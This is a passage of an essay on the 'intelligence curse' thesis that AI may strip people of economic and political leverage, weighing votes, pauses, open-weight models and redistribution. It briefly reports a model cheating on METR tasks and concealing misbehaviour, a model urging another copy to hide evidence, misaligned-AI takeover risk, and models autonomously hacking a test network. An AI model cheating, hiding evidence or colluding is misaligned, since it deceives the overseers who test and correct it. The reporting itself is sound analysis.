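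Kulveit and colleagues argue that people's efforts to resist can backfire. But timing matters, as Jedlička points out. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so workers who see replacement coming can bargain much harder than workers whom AI has already replaced.

### Votes without economic leverage

The blogger Scott Alexander expects voters to use the power they have. His Astral Codex Ten post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* responds to Laine's original essay on capital and AGI, not the later series. He suggests that governments may demand control of AI while they still can, or that so many companies and institutions may have AI that no coalition of them could overthrow the state. Democratic rules would then still apply. Voters who tolerate rich people today because capitalism needs them might be much less patient with immortal, idle plutocrats, and could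 tax their fortunes until they shrank relative to the economy. Alexander finds this outcome "pretty likely". *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, similarly assumes that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI.

The usual reply is that people's right to vote depends on their usefulness. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their people for taxes, labour and military service. If that is why rulers shared power, they might take it back once they no longer needed these things. They could do so without abolishing elections. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which people still vote while automated processes make the important decisions.

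Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts much of this argument, although his company sells AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he writes that democracy is ultimately backed by the economy's need for the whole population. Without that leverage, he fears, the social contract may stop working and a few very rich people may control policy. He thinks this may already have begun. John D. Rockefeller's fortune equalled about 2% of American GDP, or about $600 billion today, and Elon Musk had about $700 billion when Amodei wrote. But Amodei also warns billionaires that if they oppose a well-designed tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". This warning assumes that the public will still be strong enough to impose a tax.

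The vote may survive after the conditions that led rulers to grant it are gone, because parties, courts and habits can outlast the conditions that produced them. Large oil discoveries, for example, seem to have done little harm to countries that were already democratic. But those countries still needed workers and soldiers, so their experience doesn't show how a democracy would fare if it needed neither. It is plausible that votes would lose their force, but no country has tested this.

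The outcome may therefore depend on how long people keep some leverage. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments must pass taxes on AI before they lose the incentive to do so. It overstates the danger by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong about Oman. Its advice on timing is still sound, because a law passed early gives people something to defend.

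A loss of influence also does not have to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. By that definition, people in a country that has handed most of its administration to AI are not permanently disempowered if they can still vote to take the work away from AI.

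### Pensioners, children and the price of goodwill

Pensioners are already in roughly the position the thesis predicts for most people. Most of them don't work, yet politicians are notoriously afraid to cut their benefits. A group can evidently lose its economic role and keep its political power. This is a serious problem for any version of the thesis in which people quickly lose political power once their work isn't needed.

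But pensioners live among workers. Younger people have parents to support and expect to grow old themselves, so they also depend on the state's promise to pay pensions. The officials who pay the pensions and the police who would face any protests are workers too. In the future Drago and Laine describe, nearly everyone would be in the pensioners' position, and few workers would be left to take their side. Pensioners would also be more exposed than workers if the state broke its promises, because they may go hungry without their pensions, whereas workers who lose their savings can earn more.

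Goodwill could protect people whose work is not needed even if their votes do not. Politicians and rich people are not purely selfish, and supporting others takes a smaller share of output as an economy grows. If supporting everyone who cannot earn a living takes 5% of output, and output grows tenfold while the standard of support stays the same, the share falls to 0.5%. A few generous owners could then pay for everybody. This also weakens the argument that competition between states would push them to drop such support, because a state is unlikely to lose a war by giving up half a percent of its output.

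The calculation assumes that prices stay the same, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-run businesses to bid up the price of land and energy. Suppose half the cost of support goes to land and energy, and their prices rise tenfold. Support then takes 2.75% of the larger economy, which is more than five times the share in the first calculation but still less than today's. Scarcity would therefore have to become severe before support became unaffordable. The greater problem with relying on goodwill is that the people supported have no say in how long it lasts.

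Drago's example of this is the expanded child tax credit that the United States introduced in 2021. By his figures, it lifted 3.7 million children out of poverty and cut child poverty by nearly half. The first payments also reduced the share of low-income families with children that did not have enough to eat by 7.5 percentage points, a drop of a quarter. Congress did not renew the credit, and child poverty jumped the following year.

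The credit is good evidence that goodwill is unreliable, but it does not fit well with the rest of Drago's argument. Children are future taxpayers, so by his account the American government had a financial reason to invest in them, but it stopped anyway. Pensioners offer no such return, yet they kept their benefits. One obvious difference is that pensioners can vote and children cannot. If that explains the contrast, political power protects people better than their value to the treasury does, and Drago's thesis depends heavily on whether elections continue to matter.

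### Would something else happen first?

Some critics argue that people are more likely to lose control through a coup carried out with AI, or through AI-written propaganda and lobbying, than through the slow loss of economic importance that Drago and Laine warn about. Davidson is also more worried about coups, which he thinks would concentrate power further. Others expect misaligned AI to kill or overpower everyone before unemployment becomes the main problem, since AI that can do every job in the economy can also make weapons.

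Laine does not dispute that these things could happen first. He argues that coups and lobbying become easier as people's economic role shrinks, and he agrees that propaganda is a separate danger, which the series mentions only in passing. He also accepts that incentives will not matter if misaligned AI kills everyone in the next few years. If it does not, states may fight one another with increasingly dangerous AI while having little reason to care what happens to their people.

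In March 1920, right-wing troops seized Berlin in the Kapp Putsch. Workers went on a general strike, many officials refused to cooperate, and the new government collapsed within days. It needed millions of people to run the country after the soldiers had taken the city. A regime with AI to run its offices and power stations could have held out until the strikers ran short of food.

But a coup could happen before mass unemployment. The plotters would need control of the armed forces and of enough of the administration to govern, and AI could take over the work of soldiers and officials while most people still had jobs in shops and hospitals or on building sites. Employment figures and tax receipts, the signs that Drago and Laine propose to watch, could then look normal until the day of the coup.

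## Can the curse be broken?

A government that waits for tax receipts to fall before it acts may act too late. Drago and Laine therefore want engineers and lawmakers to start while employers and states still need people. They propose to "avert" catastrophes by building defences against engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and misaligned AI. They would "diffuse" AI by putting it in many people's hands, first as tools that make workers more productive and later as agents that earn money for individual users. They would also "democratize" institutions by strengthening courts, legislatures and anti-corruption laws, so that governments still serve people who have lost their economic leverage.

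The proposals rest on differential technological development, which means speeding up protective or empowering technologies relative to dangerous ones. This changes the order in which technologies arrive, without requiring anyone to abandon a line of research. A quick way to make vaccines is far more useful if it comes five years before a quick way to design viruses than five years after. Drago and Laine apply the same reasoning to jobs. They want tools that need a skilled user to spread well before systems that replace the user, so that people have time to build savings, skills and companies of their own.

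Each part depends on the others. Spreading powerful AI also gives it to criminals. Drago and Laine expect small accidents to change little, but they think governments would take control of AI if a terrorist used it to kill many people, or if an AI system tried to do so by itself. So defences have to improve as access widens. Wide access then keeps people economically useful for longer, which gives them time and influence to reform their institutions before that usefulness fades.

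### Defence and open access

Much of what Drago and Laine list under "avert" would be worth having even without AI. Companies that make DNA to order would check their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences, including unfamiliar ones. Cities would test wastewater for new pathogens, and ultraviolet lamps in ventilation systems would kill germs in the air. In cybersecurity, Drago and Laine worry most about old code in organisations with little expertise, especially code that runs physical infrastructure, and they suggest having AI rewrite it. They want governments to pay for these projects the way the United States paid for Covid vaccines through Operation Warp Speed. They expect several layers of defence together to stop most threats, but don't expect any single layer to hold on its own.

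Attackers' tools have improved very quickly since they wrote. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. However, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that restrict ordinary users.

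Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can often switch off its safeguards. Developers publish these models' weights, the numbers that make them work, so that others can run and modify them, and nobody can recall the copies. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best proprietary ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) found that on 3 December the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a public proprietary model had first reached 93 days earlier. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* gives a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions are unpublished.

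AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open models lag the frontier in hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If the lag stays there, people could download a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking skills sometime in 2027. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in frontier models' abilities. But open models are already dangerous. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update.

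A few months is very little time to replace the software of a water company. Open-weight models do also help defenders, since a hospital can run one privately and no supplier can withdraw it. Drago and Laine add that a rogue AI would find it harder to take over a world in which many others had capable AI. That seems right for a single rogue system, but it is less reassuring about a thousand small attackers, because a defender has to stop all of them. On present evidence, at least in cybersecurity, AI capabilities are spreading ("diffuse") much faster than protections against their dangers ("avert").

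### The case for a pause

If defences take years to build and attackers' tools improve in months, delaying the tools is the obvious way to get the defences first. Advocates of a pause can point out that researchers cannot yet verify what goals an advanced AI system has, and that a mistake might be impossible to correct. A pause would also serve Drago and Laine's main aim, because employers would still need people while it lasted.

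The campaign group PauseAI proposes a global body that would decide when anyone may train AI models above a fairly low size limit or release general-purpose ones, even if individual countries objected. Drago and Laine reject the proposal because of the power this body would hold, arguing that whoever controls the technology that does everyone's work controls the economy. They cite the Soviet Union, where Marxists expected a temporary dictatorship to wither away, but it gave Stalin his powers instead. PauseAI concedes that centralising AI could create a single point of failure.

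But a body that forbids large training runs doesn't need to own any powerful AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear plants without having a bomb. The Soviet comparison is a much better fit for another proposal that Drago and Laine criticise. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted the American government to lead a project to build AGI, which would leave one state holding it.

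The practical objection to a pause is stronger. As training becomes cheaper, inspectors would have to watch more and more computers, and a permanent ban could eventually require a lot of surveillance. Drago and Laine quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a camera that the authorities can monitor. Bostrom described it to show what might be necessary if ordinary people could cause mass destruction, and a pause on a few enormous data centres would need far less surveillance. Governments could more easily enforce a shorter delay, holding back the open release of models with dangerous hacking skills until defenders had used the closed versions to repair their systems. This is a limited form of central control, and it would fit Drago and Laine's plan better than releasing everything at once.

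### Tools that need their users

The first stage of "diffuse" tries to keep human work valuable. Drago and Laine want more AI that works like a hammer, which makes a carpenter more productive but is useless without one. Their examples include better interfaces, headsets that feed advice to a worker during a task, and models that a small business can easily train on its own knowledge. They also suggest systems that do only part of an agent's job, such as drawing up plans while a person chooses the goal and carries out the work.

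Some critics doubt that any technology keeps people necessary. One suggested that such a technology would have to be an extension of the brain that could not function alone, which AI agents clearly are not. Unlike a carpenter's hammer, software can also learn its user's job, because records of how an expert corrects its mistakes can be used to train it to work without the expert. Drago and Laine see this danger, and want individuals and small firms to keep such data away from the large AI companies.

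The American payroll data suggest that the design of AI matters, since the decline in young workers' jobs was concentrated where people used AI to automate tasks. But companies will buy AI that assists workers only while it beats AI that replaces them. Drago and Laine admit that agents may win in the long run and that augmenting workers is not a permanent solution, but they mainly want to gain time.

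They also argue that states would keep investing in people if even a small fraction remained useful, because nobody knows in advance who will be exceptional. That could justify testing every child but hardly educating every child well, just as a football club scouts thousands of children and trains only the few it picks.

The time available to break the curse depends partly on how fast AI learns to do long tasks. The research nonprofit METR explains how it measures this in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its researchers time human experts on tasks, mostly in software, and then estimate the length of task an AI agent can complete at a given success rate. In early 2025 that length was doubling every seven months. Drago and Laine wrote that, on that trend, AI would take almost seven years to reach month-long tasks at 80% reliability and almost nine to reach year-long ones,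 though they thought breakthroughs would probably shorten the wait.

The pace has since increased. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which quotes METR's data file as of October 2026, gives a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023. The best model in the file, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 6.7. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 54 times as long, or nearly six doublings. At the current rate, AI would reach month-long tasks around spring 2028, almost four years earlier than Drago and Laine's figure implies. AISI found a similar pace in hacking, estimating in February 2026 that the 80% horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

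Nobody can estimate the date from the chart with much confidence, because the newest models are too capable for the test to measure reliably. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated so often that its 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR declined to endorse either figure. As of October, its data file had no 80% horizon for any model newer than the early Mythos Preview.

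A month-long horizon would also not mean that AI could do most people's jobs. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the human completion times used to measure them are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project. Agents do worse on messier work. Drago and Laine expected vague jobs that depend on context to last longer for the same reason. However, the period in which software work needs both people and AI looks several years shorter than they had hoped.

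### Agents that earn for their owners

Drago and Laine want people to earn a living from AI that they own or direct once AI outperforms most workers. Each person would have an agent trained closely on their judgement, taste and knowledge. The agent would do business for them, and they would keep its earnings and pay income tax on them. In principle this would restore the incentive that the curse removes, because a government would again collect more revenue when ordinary people did well.

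Customers need a reason to pay for one person's agent when a standard one is cheaper. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a standard agent can manage a restaurant's purchasing for $10,000 a year. A retired chef's agent uses the chef's knowledge of which local suppliers are reliable, which saves the restaurant a further $4,000 a year, so the chef can charge up to $14,000. If both agents cost $10,000 to run, the chef earns at most $4,000. That income comes entirely from what only the chef knows, so it disappears once the standard agent has the same information.

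An AI agent could still make money for someone who owned the computers it ran on, or shares in the business it worked for. But that income would come from capital, so people who started without capital would need someone to give it to them. Open-weight models stop a few companies from charging whatever they like for AI, but they do not solve this problem, because employers can also use them to replace staff.

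Drago and Laine also want a law that bars AI systems from owning assets or shares, sitting on boards or serving as senior executives. They concede that this sounds silly now, but want the principle in place before companies are tempted to break it. The law would block the last stage of pyramid replacement, in which boards replace their executives with AI. It could not stop a human director from approving whatever the AI recommended. It also would not spread ownership, since a country could obey the law even if a few people owned everything.

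Drago has a commercial interest in this remedy. He co-founded Workshop Labs, a company that built AI models aligned to individual users, and described its approach to privacy in the Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025), a podcast interview. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Workshop Labs has since joined Thinking Machines Lab, where Drago is now on the technical staff. The company says it aims to make AI easier to understand and to adapt to people's needs. In March 2026, when it had about 120 employees, Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026) reported that it was building tools to work with people instead of aiming for full automation.

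His employer would benefit if customers came to prefer customised AI and governments decided against central control, so his claim that customised agents can compete with standard ones deserves scrutiny. It is also the least tested part of the plan. The company's history is a little discouraging too. The start-up was founded to spread power more widely, but within about a year of that interview it joined a larger company with a huge supply of Nvidia's chips.

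### Stronger institutions

Under "democratize", Drago and Laine propose campaign finance reform, stricter anti-corruption laws and a more competent civil service. They also want courts and legislatures to work faster, because a president with AI could draft and carry out a thousand orders in the time a court takes to hear one case, and so govern without any real check. This part of the plan has the best historical support, since Norway had strong institutions before it found oil, but it is also the part AI companies and engineers can do least about.

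AI could help in some ways. Drago and Laine imagine systems that trace which companies lobbied for a bill, or tell a politician what voters think in far more detail than a poll. AI auditors could check a company's confidential records and report only whether it had obeyed the law. But the auditors would have to be trustworthy, because people would believe a dishonest one, which would make it worse than having no auditor. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol concealed misbehaviour as well as cheating, and OpenAI reported an incident in which a model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence.

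### Sharing the money

Redistribution would let AI take over the work while people share the proceeds. A universal basic income pays everyone a regular sum, and wealth taxes could help fund it. Profit caps limit what investors can keep, and public ownership gives citizens a share of the companies. These policies could work even if human skills had no market value, which is a considerable advantage over relying on tools that require human users.

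Drago and Laine include some redistribution in their plan. They want governments to prepare a wealth fund that would own stakes in highly automated companies and be required to pay citizens a fixed percentage. They also suggest that constitutions might require governments to meet basic needs. But they reject relying on such schemes alone, because a government that no longer needs its people could stop paying them, and the rich might gain control of policy before the payments began.

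Promises made in advance can fail. OpenAI limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their money in 2019, but dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, long before it had earned the enormous profits the cap was meant to limit. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. In 2016, after oil prices fell, the governor vetoed about half of the dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's capital but does not guarantee the payments. Drago and Laine's fixed percentage would therefore protect people only if it were very hard to repeal.

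Public ownership also has to begin early because it requires so much money. A fund that paid out 4% a year would need $250,000 per person to give everyone $10,000 annually. Norway's fund holds more than that for each Norwegian. The United States would need about $85 trillion, more than twice its annual output. A government could hardly buy so much after AI had driven up share prices, so it would have to acquire its stakes beforehand or take them by law.

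Drago and Laine cite Saffron Huang and Sam Manning, who argued in 2025 for acting before AGI instead of redistributing wealth afterwards. People who still earn wages and can still strike can more easily demand a share of the wealth. It is also harder to take away an asset someone owns than to cancel a future payment, although a family in need may have to sell the asset. The US government already gives people assets on a small scale, for reasons unrelated to AI. Under a 2025 tax law, it provides $1,000 for an investment account for each eligible child born from 2025 to 2028. At 5% a year after inflation, that grows to about $2,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday, or roughly two weeks' pay for a typical full-time worker.
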